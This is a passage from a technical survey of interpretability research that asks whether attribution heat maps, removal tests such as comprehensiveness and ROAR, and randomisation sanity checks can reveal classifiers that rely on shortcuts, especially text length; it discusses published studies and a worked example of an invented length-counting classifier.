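| Integrated gradients, padding token as baseline | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

For BERT, the size of the gradient was the best method by a wide margin, and its precision on the other two datasets was at least 0.99 for every rule. For the LSTM, it found only about half of the planted pairs. Gradient times input found all of the planted single tokens in the LSTM's reviews but only 59% of them in BERT's. Success on an easy shortcut also didn't carry over to a slightly harder one. On the LSTM, gradient times input fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the token needed a second one to count.

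The settings of a method mattered as much as the choice of method. With integrated gradients on BERT, the planted token ranked first in 99% of the IMDB reviews when the baseline consisted of mask tokens, in 59% when it consisted of zero vectors, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text, and in 28% when it consisted of padding tokens. With mask tokens, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the figure from 99% to 80%. A developer who chose padding tokens would see another word at the top of most heat maps, even though the network relied on the planted token. All these figures come from single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance, but the differences here are large.

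### Why the same score fails for length

The Amazon reviews that Baillargeon and colleagues selected by length meet the first two requirements of such a benchmark: they contain a planted shortcut, and the network was shown to rely on it. However, the precision measure also needs a list of the tokens that make up the shortcut. All $n$ tokens of a text contribute equally to its length, so $k = n$. The top $n$ tokens are the whole text, so precision is 1 for every method, including one that ranks the words at random.

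Zhou and colleagues measure the share of all attribution that falls inside the modified part of the input. They note that this share is automatically 100% if the entire image is modified, and they require every modification to be local. Bastings and colleagues also restrict their protocol to shortcuts that highlighting can show. They doubt that a person could recognise even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted words.

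Choosing a method by its score on planted words could even make length harder to detect. Gradient size did best on BERT, and LIME was more precise on average when it masked words than when it deleted them. Gradient size and LIME with masking both hold length constant.

Zhou and colleagues planted watermarks, noise, blur and changes of brightness or hue in parts of bird photographs with random labels. SHAP did best overall, yet on average it placed only 69% of its attribution in the modified area when that area covered 40% of the image. Heat maps also often revealed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even though the network used both. This weakness would affect short texts in particular, because a network that relies on length identifies them by the absence of further words, which a heat map cannot colour.

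### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether an explanation would alert someone to a shortcut they didn't know to look for. They trained image classifiers on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In one class of each dataset, they planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

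To check whether a network relied on the artefact, they added it to clean images that the network had put in another class, and counted how often the network switched to the artefact's class. They called a network spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time. Then they compared heat maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

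One of several comparisons is between a spurious network's heat map and the correct map, which highlights only the artefact. Another compares a normal network's heat map for the same image with that artefact-only map, so a high score is a false alarm. The ranges below cover four methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation (which discards negative values on the way back through the network).

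| Images | Tag, network relies on it | Tag, network ignores it | Blur, network relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.29–0.35 |

Heat maps found the tag reasonably well when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the network did not, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network relies on it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). For blur, no method achieved more than weak similarity on any dataset. The size of this failure is uncertain, because another table in the appendix gives blur scores of 0.49 to 0.92 on hand X-rays, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

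Of the artefacts in this study, blur most resembles length. People who see a highlighted tag know at once what is wrong. But blur has no shape of its own and is a relation between neighbouring pixels, so even if a map highlighted the entire background, people couldn't tell whether the grass, the colour or the blur had mattered. Heat maps from a network that relies on length pose a similar problem, because each highlighted word suggests that its meaning was the reason.

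Blur differs from length in that it has a location. Adebayo and colleagues blurred the background and left the rest of the image sharp, so they could draw the correct attribution map. They describe all three of their artefacts as "spatially localized". Blur also changes pixel values, so a better attribution method might find it, whereas a method that scores individual words has no score for length.

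### Information that people do not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that heat maps can contain evidence of a shortcut even when people cannot see it. They tested this with a second network instead of a human viewer. For each artefact, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the second network on explanations from 70 classifiers in each group, then gave it single explanations from the remaining 60 and had it predict which group each classifier belonged to. Its accuracy is the *explainer divergence score*, and 0.5 means that the explanations contain no usable information.

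The images showed simple computer-generated shapes, and the artefacts were a small square, a stripe, and noise added to every pixel. With integrated gradients, the scores on one dataset were 0.80 for the square, 0.83 for the stripe and 0.72 for the noise. On the other dataset, they were 1.00, 0.996 and 0.987. Because the noise covers the whole image, it resembles length more than a blurred background does. It was the hardest artefact to detect on the first dataset, but the second network still did far better than chance.

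Even for clean images from classes that had never contained the noise, the second network was right 98% of the time on one dataset and 61% on the other. Cardozo and colleagues say they could see no sign of the shortcut in such heat maps, although they didn't test whether other people could. Training on an artefact apparently changes how a network processes unrelated images too. Adebayo and colleagues similarly found that their spurious and normal networks usually produced quite different heat maps of the same clean image, but a person who has only one of the two networks can't make that comparison.

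Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity index. In their tests, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the correct map, almost the 1.000 that a perfect explanation scores. Adebayo and colleagues had found that two random images score close to zero, so the index probably depends heavily on the images and on how researchers scale them. It is safer to use the index to compare conditions within one study than to treat its values as absolute grades.

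The reply shows only that the information exists, which is a weaker result than its title suggests. The second network learned from 140 classifiers with known labels, and the researchers trained it separately for each artefact. Someone who doesn't already know the shortcut couldn't assemble those training examples.

### Maps that follow the image instead of the training

A heat map can highlight a real shortcut for reasons other than the model's use of it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the second, half of each had the watermark, so it didn't help predict the animal. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark,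 because their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where it no longer predicted the animal.

The researchers then applied five attribution methods to test pictures with and without the watermark. The watermark's location received about twice the average importance when the mark was there and about the average when it wasn't, regardless of which pictures the network had been trained on. The presence of the mark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the scores, while whether the mark had predicted the animal in training explained 2% to 3%. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a network.

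Clark and colleagues also tested a shortcut that affected performance more. They darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures across the entire image. Performance fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness stopped predicting the class, whereas the watermark networks still reached 0.86 without the watermark. The importance that the methods assigned to lightness again didn't depend noticeably on whether the network had learned to use it. With most methods, it depended on how bright the test picture was. This makes it less likely that the watermark result arose only because those networks relied on the watermark in part.

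Lightness is a property of the whole image, so it is a closer analogue of text length than blur is. The experiment was possible only because the researchers encoded each picture by hue, lightness and saturation, which gave lightness its own input values and therefore its own attribution scores. Testing length the same way would require a text classifier that takes the word count as a separate input.

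For words, vector size may be the equivalent of brightness, though Clark and colleagues didn't test text. Kobayashi and colleagues found that rare words had larger vectors than common ones in BERT. Some attribution scores grow with vector size, so they could favour rare and expressive words whatever the network had learned, and the resulting map would look sensible even for a network that only counts.

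### Can people detect the faulty model?

Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explanations lowered students' trust in a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the task on a larger scale and measured understanding instead of trust. They recruited 1,150 people online for three experiments and analysed the results of 723 after screening. Each person studied pictures together with the classifier's answers, and most also saw heat maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers to new pictures without heat maps.

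In the experiment with wolves and huskies (242 people), participants who had never seen a heat map predicted 63% of the answers correctly in the last round. Those who had seen maps from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions of an image, predicted 84% correctly. Three of the six methods helped significantly. Heat maps also helped people understand how a classifier distinguished two families of leaves (240 people). In the third experiment, with a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes (241 people), none of the six methods helped.

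Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows where to look but not what to look for. That is enough when the map highlights snow behind a wolf, but when it highlights the ears of two similar foxes, the viewer still doesn't know which feature of the ears mattered. Their measurements support this idea, since maps were less useful the more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The problem is worse when the shortcut is length, because length isn't located in any particular word that a map could highlight.

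Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some of them about possible artefacts. For classifiers that relied on an artefact, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad heat maps, whether or not participants knew about the artefacts. For normal classifiers, it was 4 with SmoothGrad heat maps. The maps therefore made people somewhat more cautious about the faulty classifiers, but 3 is the midpoint of the scale, so participants did not clearly reject them.

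The median fell to 2 only among informed participants who used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user has chosen. The user must therefore suspect the right concept beforehand. That concept could be length, but a person who already suspects length can test for it without a heat map.

Both studies used images. In the work discussed so far, the only comparable evidence on text comes from the three students who judged the manipulated attention maps. No one seems to have shown people heat maps from a classifier known to rely on length, though the design of Colin and colleagues would suit such a test well. People who saw only the texts and the classifier's predictions might notice that it labelled every long text negative, but the coloured words in a heat map could distract people from that pattern.

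### A benchmark for length

There doesn't appear to be a published benchmark that plants a length shortcut and then grades heat maps on whether they reveal it, even in the newest work. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) comes close, but only because its test sentences happen to vary in length. It uses SHAP to score internal features of a language model, and it needs sentence pairs with a known difference because a poor result on ordinary sentences could mean either that SHAP fails or that the test can't detect success. The pairs are made by deleting the only sentiment word in a sentence, which shortens it by one word, or by adding "it was" and a sentiment word to a neutral sentence, which lengthens it by three. The change in length hardly matters for a model that relies on the words, but for a model that relies on length, the pairs would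 mix the effects of length and sentiment.

The method of Cardozo and colleagues does not need a correct map, so it could work for length. One would train many classifiers on reviews with a length gap and many on reviews without one, then test whether another network can tell their heat maps apart. With the invented classifier described earlier, the raw scores would give that network ample evidence, because they are almost equal under deletion and tiny under masking. Colours scaled to the strongest word in each text would hide how tiny the masked scores are.

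## What does deleting or masking the highlighted words prove?

A removal test deletes the highlighted words and checks whether the output changes. Unlike benchmarks with planted shortcuts, it works on any classifier. If the highlighted words determined the decision, the model should lose confidence without them, and it should lose less when other words are removed. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) reports that most measures of faithfulness for text classifiers work this way. But deleting words also shortens the text, so a model that relies on length can pass such a test with almost any heat map.

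### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two best-known removal scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

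where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a review is negative, 30% sure once the highlighted words are gone, and 85% sure when it sees only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency count as good results.

Attribution methods score every word, so someone has to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues avoid choosing a single number by deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and averaging:

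$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\big[p(x) - p(x \setminus r_k)\big]$$

$B$ is the set of five percentages, $r_k$ is the set of words removed at step $k$, and nothing is removed at step 0. The score is also calculated with the words in random order, averaged over ten runs. The comprehensiveness results include four datasets on which the classifier was BERT with an LSTM on top.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random order |
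|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies (film reviews) | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC (questions about a passage) | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

On FEVER, deleting the words with the most attention had hardly more effect than deleting random ones. LIME did far better than random in every case, so these classifiers respond to which words are missing. But LIME has an advantage in this test because it chooses its words by removing words and seeing how the output changes.

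### Forty words out of eighty

The invented classifier, whose logit depends almost entirely on the word count, gives an 80-word text a probability of 0.953. The 40 highest-scoring words each add 0.001 to the logit, and the other 40 each subtract 0.001. Deleting the 40 highest-scoring words lowers the logit from 3.0 to −1.04 and the probability to 0.261. This drop in probability, a comprehensiveness of 0.69, looks like strong evidence that the heat map is faithful.

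| Words removed | Probability after deletion | Comprehensiveness, deletion | Probability after masking | Comprehensiveness, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 highest-scoring | 0.261 | 0.691 | 0.951 | 0.002 |
| 40 random | 0.269 | 0.684 | 0.953 | 0.000 |
| 40 lowest-scoring | 0.277 | 0.676 | 0.954 | −0.002 |

Deleting 40 random words, or the 40 words that the heat map ranks last, has nearly the same effect as deleting the highlighted words, so the choice of words makes little difference. About 99% of the score comes from how many words are missing. The effect disappears when masks keep the length at 80, which points to length as the reason. A removal score therefore needs a random control of equal size and a second version that preserves the length.

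The averaged score gives a similar result. The invented classifier scores 0.154 on this text, higher than attention or gradients scored on the real film reviews, but a random order scores 0.152. Reporting only the 0.154 would make the heat map look good.

Sufficiency shows the opposite pattern. Deleting all but the 40 highest-scoring words gives a probability of 0.277 and a poor sufficiency score of 0.676. Replacing the other 40 words with masks instead gives an excellent score of −0.002. The same heat map therefore gets a good comprehensiveness score under deletion and a good sufficiency score under masking. The good sufficiency score means little, because an explanation that highlighted no words would do equally well.

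The invented classifier gives a short, 20-word text a 95.3% probability of belonging to the negative class. Deleting ten words makes the text shorter still and raises that probability to 98.2%, so comprehensiveness is −0.03. DeYoung and colleagues call a negative value counter-intuitive if the highlighted words were the reason for the prediction. Averaging over equal numbers of such long and short texts would give 0.33 and hide the difference, so removal scores are worth reporting separately for each class and for texts of different lengths.

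### Inputs unlike anything in training

A text with half its words missing is also unlike the model's training data, so a drop in confidence may only mean that the input is strange. Crothers and colleagues give the example of "The beautiful images and solemn words", which a sentiment classifier rated positive with 99.1% confidence. They replaced words with a symbol for unknown words, starting with the highest-scoring. Confidence was still 71.7% after they had replaced "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", then rose as they replaced more words, reaching 94.8% when only "words" was left. When they deleted the same words instead, confidence never fell below 88%.

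Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make the objection more precise in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. A classifier might learn the sentiment of single words without ever seeing a mask in training. If a test then masks the word, the input is a lone mask, whatever the word was. Training didn't cover that input, so the classifier's answer depends largely on its design and random starting values. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model has learned, but here it partly reflects these other factors.

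How the words are removed therefore matters. Hase and colleagues removed random words from texts in five ways and measured how much accuracy fell. Mask tokens did well, as did leaving the words in place but stopping the transformer from attending to them. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the best method for RoBERTa on film-review sentences. Replacing word vectors with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on the same data.

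These results favour masking, but they don't show which methods preserve length. The effect of blocking attention depends on how the network measures length. A head that does so by spreading its attention evenly would spread it over fewer tokens, as if the blocked words had been deleted. A network that uses the position of the last token would be unaffected unless that token was blocked. Ordinary masks may also disturb the count, since an LSTM that has never seen a mask might not count it like a normal word.

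### Retraining after removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a network loses just because the altered inputs are unfamiliar. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, with a constant colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still in the photographs, but the original network couldn't use it.

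Hooker and colleagues' method, *ROAR* (remove and retrain), scores the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the removed pixels were important, these networks should do worse than networks trained on images with random pixels removed. The researchers trained five networks for each setting to average out chance differences.

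A small artificial dataset shows why the researchers consider retraining necessary. Only four of its 16 features carry information about the label. The researchers removed the 12 useless features first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as though the ranking had found something important. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they began removing the informative features.

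Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random on the photographs. SmoothGrad didn't beat random either, but two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, beat random by a wide margin.

A result below random is surprising, because a ranking with no information should do about as well as chance. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, which may explain the result. For example, removing a bird's outline leaves a gap in the shape of the bird. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR scores, so the ranking of methods may depend partly on how blurred their maps are.

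ROAR is also harder to interpret on text, because the same information often appears twice. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a faithful map might highlight only "great". With "great" masked, a retrained network can still learn from "liked", so the result doesn't show whether the map was wrong or the text repeated itself. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with *recursive ROAR*, which masks the top 10% of tokens, retrains the network, scores the remaining tokens again, and repeats until everything is masked. On the artificial dataset from the original ROAR paper, with the weights of a linear model as scores, recursive ROAR gave the same curve as the correct ranking, while ordinary ROAR did not.

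They masked words instead of deleting them because length "is an information source unrelated to importance measures". They tested attention, gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on eight datasets, with five training runs each. No method was consistently the most faithful, and the results depended on both the dataset and the network. They tested attention only on the LSTM because they did not try to reduce RoBERTa's many attention heads to one score per word. On the Diabetes discharge summaries, gradients beat the random baseline only in the recursive version. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients and were rarely worth the extra computation.

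### Would retraining expose reliance on length?

Baillargeon and colleagues selected Amazon reviews by length, with at most 79 tokens if positive and at least 90 if negative. If a researcher masked half the tokens in every review and retrained, the lengths would stay the same, and the new network could again reach 100% accuracy by counting tokens, whether the masks covered the highlighted words or random ones. By the Recursive ROAR test, none of the attribution methods would be faithful, which is a fair assessment of heat maps of the original network.

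But recursive ROAR would give the same result for a network that really did read the reviews. Suppose someone trained a classifier on reviews without a length gap, then applied recursive ROAR to its heat maps using the reviews with the gap. Even if the maps were perfectly faithful, removing the words they highlight might not lower the retrained networks' accuracy, because those networks could learn to count words instead. Length is a redundant clue that stays in place after masking and that rescoring the words can't detect.

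Deletion wouldn't solve this. Deleting half of each review leaves positive reviews with at most 40 tokens and negative ones with at least 45. The gap is narrower, but the lengths still don't overlap, so a retrained network can find a new cut-off. The original network, with its old cut-off, would misclassify many of the shortened negative reviews. Retraining would hide these errors, which might have exposed the network's reliance on length.

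The last point on the curve is the most informative. Every token is masked, so a retrained network can use only the input's length and how common each class is. Madsen and colleagues report this point because it reveals biases in the data, and they state that length bias is not a concern in their eight datasets. High accuracy with every token masked would show that the labels can be predicted from length, but not that the original network predicted them that way.

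Their summary score would also break down. It compares how far accuracy falls below the random curve with how far it could fall:

$$\frac{\int \big[a_{\text{random}}(s) - a_{\text{method}}(s)\big]\,ds}{\int \big[a_{\text{random}}(s) - a_{\text{all}}\big]\,ds}$$

Here $a(s)$ is accuracy with a share $s$ of the tokens masked, and $a_{\text{all}}$ is accuracy with all of them masked. If the model reaches 100% accuracy from length alone, both integrals are zero and the score is undefined.

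### Models trained to accept masks

Retraining takes a lot of compute, and it tests new networks instead of the one being explained. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) propose preparing the classifier for masked inputs during fine-tuning. They leave half of each batch unmasked and mask a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. Models such as RoBERTa are usually pretrained with only about 12% or 15% of tokens masked, and they may lose the ability to handle masked tokens during fine-tuning.

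A statistical check compares the network's internal vectors for a masked text with those for randomly masked texts from a validation set. If they are similar enough, the researchers mask the text's highest-scoring tokens step by step, as in recursive ROAR, but without retraining. They tried nine attribution methods on 16 datasets with two sizes of RoBERTa. Methods that work by masking words were generally more faithful than gradient methods, and training the network on masked text also improved some gradient methods. Because the network has been trained this way and each test takes little compute, a search can look for the masking order that scores best.

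Hase and colleagues use a similar remedy. They add a copy of each training text that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets but made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with words removed. It also almost eliminated the differences between masking, deletion and blocked attention. However, removal scores often became worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, the best comprehensiveness found by random search fell from 55.78 to 31.62. Part of the higher score had apparently come from the model not being trained on texts with missing words.

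If a classifier relies on length, training it to accept masks would make this easier to detect, because the test examines that classifier instead of a replacement. Its accuracy would stay high whichever words were masked. But if the data has a length gap, this training might also cause a classifier to rely on length. When most of a review is masked and the label stays the same, length is almost the only clue left, so the training rewards a network for using it. Developers would need to remove the gap from the data first.

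### High scores without better explanations

Removal scores can also rise without any change in the explanations. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) wrapped a classifier in a second network that detects whether an input is a complete text, the highlighted words alone (the top 10% in each text), or the text without them. For a complete text, the wrapper returns the classifier's normal answer, so the predictions and heat maps stay the same. For a text without its highlighted words, it sets the confidence in the predicted class to zero. This raises the comprehensiveness score, which measures how far confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed.

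| Method | Movies | Movies, wrapped | BoolQ | BoolQ, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Even randomly highlighted words, wrapped in this way, scored higher than any ordinary method. Hsia and colleagues report identical random results for the two datasets, so one row may be a copy of the other. The most important control would be to delete random words from the wrapped attention model and see whether the effect is the same. Their figures don't show this, because they trained a separate detector for each method.

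Nobody is likely to deploy such a wrapper by accident, but a length threshold can have the same effect without any tampering. In the threshold version of the invented classifier, which switches at 50 words, deleting any five words from a 52-word text lowers the probability from 0.953 to 0.047. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.91 whichever five words a heat map highlights, which is higher than any score in the table.

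Hase and colleagues compared LIME with a search that tries random sets of words and keeps the one that scores best, giving both the same amount of computation. The random search achieved better sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. It has an advantage because it optimises the score directly, but its success also means that a good score requires little insight into the classifier.

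Comparisons between models are even less reliable. Crothers and colleagues masked each text's tokens in order of integrated gradients score, highest first, until the prediction changed. Their *fidelity* score is 100% minus the average share of tokens masked. On Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless, BERT and RoBERTa had nearly equal F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7, but fidelity was 30.4% for BERT and 11.8% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's prediction never changed for 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT.

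This doesn't make RoBERTa's explanations worse. About 91% of the comments were harmless, and hiding words in a harmless comment shouldn't make it toxic. Crothers and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's stability may be an advantage against attacks that remove words. They still consider removal scores useful for comparing explanations of the same model, though the invented classifier shows that these scores also depend on how the words are removed. Deleting words from the 80-word text in order of their importance scores changes the prediction at the 30th word, so fidelity is 62.5%. Masking them instead never changes the prediction, so fidelity is zero. RoBERTa's results also show that an unchanged prediction after masking isn't enough to establish that a model relies on length.

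### Removal tests on language models' own explanations

Language models can list the important words themselves, and removing those words can test these self-explanations. Madsen and colleagues asked a model to list the words needed to classify a text, replaced them with "[REDACTED]", and asked for the classification again in a new session, allowing "unknown" as an answer. They counted the explanation as faithful if the model could no longer classify the text. This test uses only the model's written answers, whereas comprehensiveness requires its probabilities.

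The results varied by model and task. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters reliably named the necessary words when judging whether one text followed from another and when answering simple questions about a short story, but not for film reviews. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, did far better on the reviews. Both models date from 2023, so the pattern may not hold for current ones. A failure is also hard to interpret, because a different prompt might have produced a better list of words.

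The researchers used a marker because deletion can leave ungrammatical text. But language models usually split an unusual string such as "[REDACTED]" into several tokens, so replacing a short word with it can make the text longer. A model that relied on length might then change its answer because of the added tokens rather than the missing word. A marker with the same number of tokens as the word it replaces would avoid this. Redacting an equal number of random words would show whether the model's choice of words mattered.

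## What do tests with random weights and random labels rule out?

Removal tests change the text and leave the network unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did the reverse. They kept the image, erased what the network had learned, and checked whether the heat map changed. A map that stays the same can't reflect anything the network learned.

### Random weights

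The first test replaces a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and produces a new heat map after each step. A variant randomises a single layer each time and leaves the others intact. The researchers used 17 steps for Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and also tested smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

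They compared the maps with the structural similarity index, with a measure of edge directions, and with Spearman's rank correlation. The rank correlation is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They calculated it both on the signed scores and on their absolute values.

When the weights were randomized, the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, so these methods passed. The maps from guided backpropagation and from its combination with Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained network.

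For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The correlation between absolute values stayed high, and the bird in one of the photographs was still recognisable, because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose three pixels have the values 0, 1 and 5. Random gradients of −2, 3 and −1 give products of 0, 3 and −5, while another random set, 1, −2 and 2, gives 0, −2 and 10. The signs differ, but both times the brightest pixel has the largest absolute score and the black pixel scores zero.

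### Random labels

The second test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it predicts more than 95% of them correctly. It can only do this by memorising the labels, so it does no better than chance on new images. An explanation of how images relate to their labels should therefore look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

Gradient maps changed considerably, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. Integrated gradients and gradient times input changed many of the signs, but the digit remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

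### Disputes about the test

Whether a method passes can depend on how researchers display the scores. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) cites a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients pass if the scores keep their signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports a rank correlation near zero for integrated gradients once the last layer is random.

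Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the random-weights test because of the task. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so the correct map highlights it, and an untrained network's map may do the same. They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from an untrained network's. In one, they combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the test is too weak to show which method is better.

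Binder and colleagues object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. For two patches from the same place in two maps, the structural similarity index is

$$\frac{k + 2\,m\,m'}{k + m^2 + m'^2}\cdot\frac{q + 2c}{q + v + v'}$$

where $m$ and $m'$ are the averages of the two patches, $v$ and $v'$ their variances, $c$ is their covariance, and $k$ and $q$ are small constants. Two maps of independent random noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes the second factor very small. A method that returned nothing but noise would therefore get close to the best possible score.

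Binder and colleagues also show that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake in the background, random layers above them can't recover that information, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. ResNet-34, another image network, has connections that carry information past some of its layers. When they randomised one of those layers, the network's logits stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should hardly have changed.

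In Binder and colleagues' own removal test, which blurs the highest-scoring regions, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients. That result isn't conclusive, because guided backpropagation did worse than random when Hooker and colleagues retrained networks after removal. Several of Binder's co-authors also helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, another method that does poorly in the randomisation test. Still, Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the network's behaviour changes, and they advise using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

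### Text classifiers that agree on the answer

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, adapted the test to text. They used four transformers, including BERT and RoBERTa, on four datasets: financial headlines, sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews, and biographies labelled by profession. For each of the 16 combinations of transformer and dataset, they trained two classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers on top of the pretrained encoder. The two classifiers predicted the same class for 88% to 98% of the texts, depending on the combination.

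Zafar and colleagues then compared the top quarter of the tokens in each classifier's heat map. They measured overlap by dividing the number of tokens in both top quarters by the number in at least one. If each top quarter contains eight tokens and they share six, the overlap is 6/10, or 60%. Two random rankings would overlap by about 14%. They also compared the first classifier with an "untrained" copy, in which they had randomised the layers above the encoder again. The table shows the average overlap for texts on which both networks predicted the same class.

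| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and "untrained" classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| Kernel SHAP (Shapley values estimated from a sample) | 65% | 29% |

For one film-review sentence about a suspense story, both trained classifiers predicted a positive review. With the plain gradient, the first classifier's top six tokens included "substance", "rather" and "coloring", while the second's included "heart", "suspense" and the two pieces of "deftly". They shared only "at" and "yarn", an overlap of 20%. A reader would get different reasons for the same prediction from the two classifiers' maps.

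Zafar and colleagues call the two classifiers almost functionally equivalent, but classifiers can predict the same classes without computing the same function. Integrated gradients provably give identical scores for networks that compute the same function, so the 56% overlap shows that these two differ in some way that their predicted classes don't reveal. Each map could therefore be faithful to its own network, but it would be a mistake to treat either map as the reason why the text is positive.

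The result for the untrained copy is also less damaging than it looks, because the copy keeps the encoder, which contains most of the network and everything it learned about language in pretraining. Binder's objection therefore applies here too. The three gradient methods also used the size of each token's score vector, which discards the sign. Kernel SHAP kept the sign, and it was the only method whose maps changed much more for the untrained copy than for another trained classifier.

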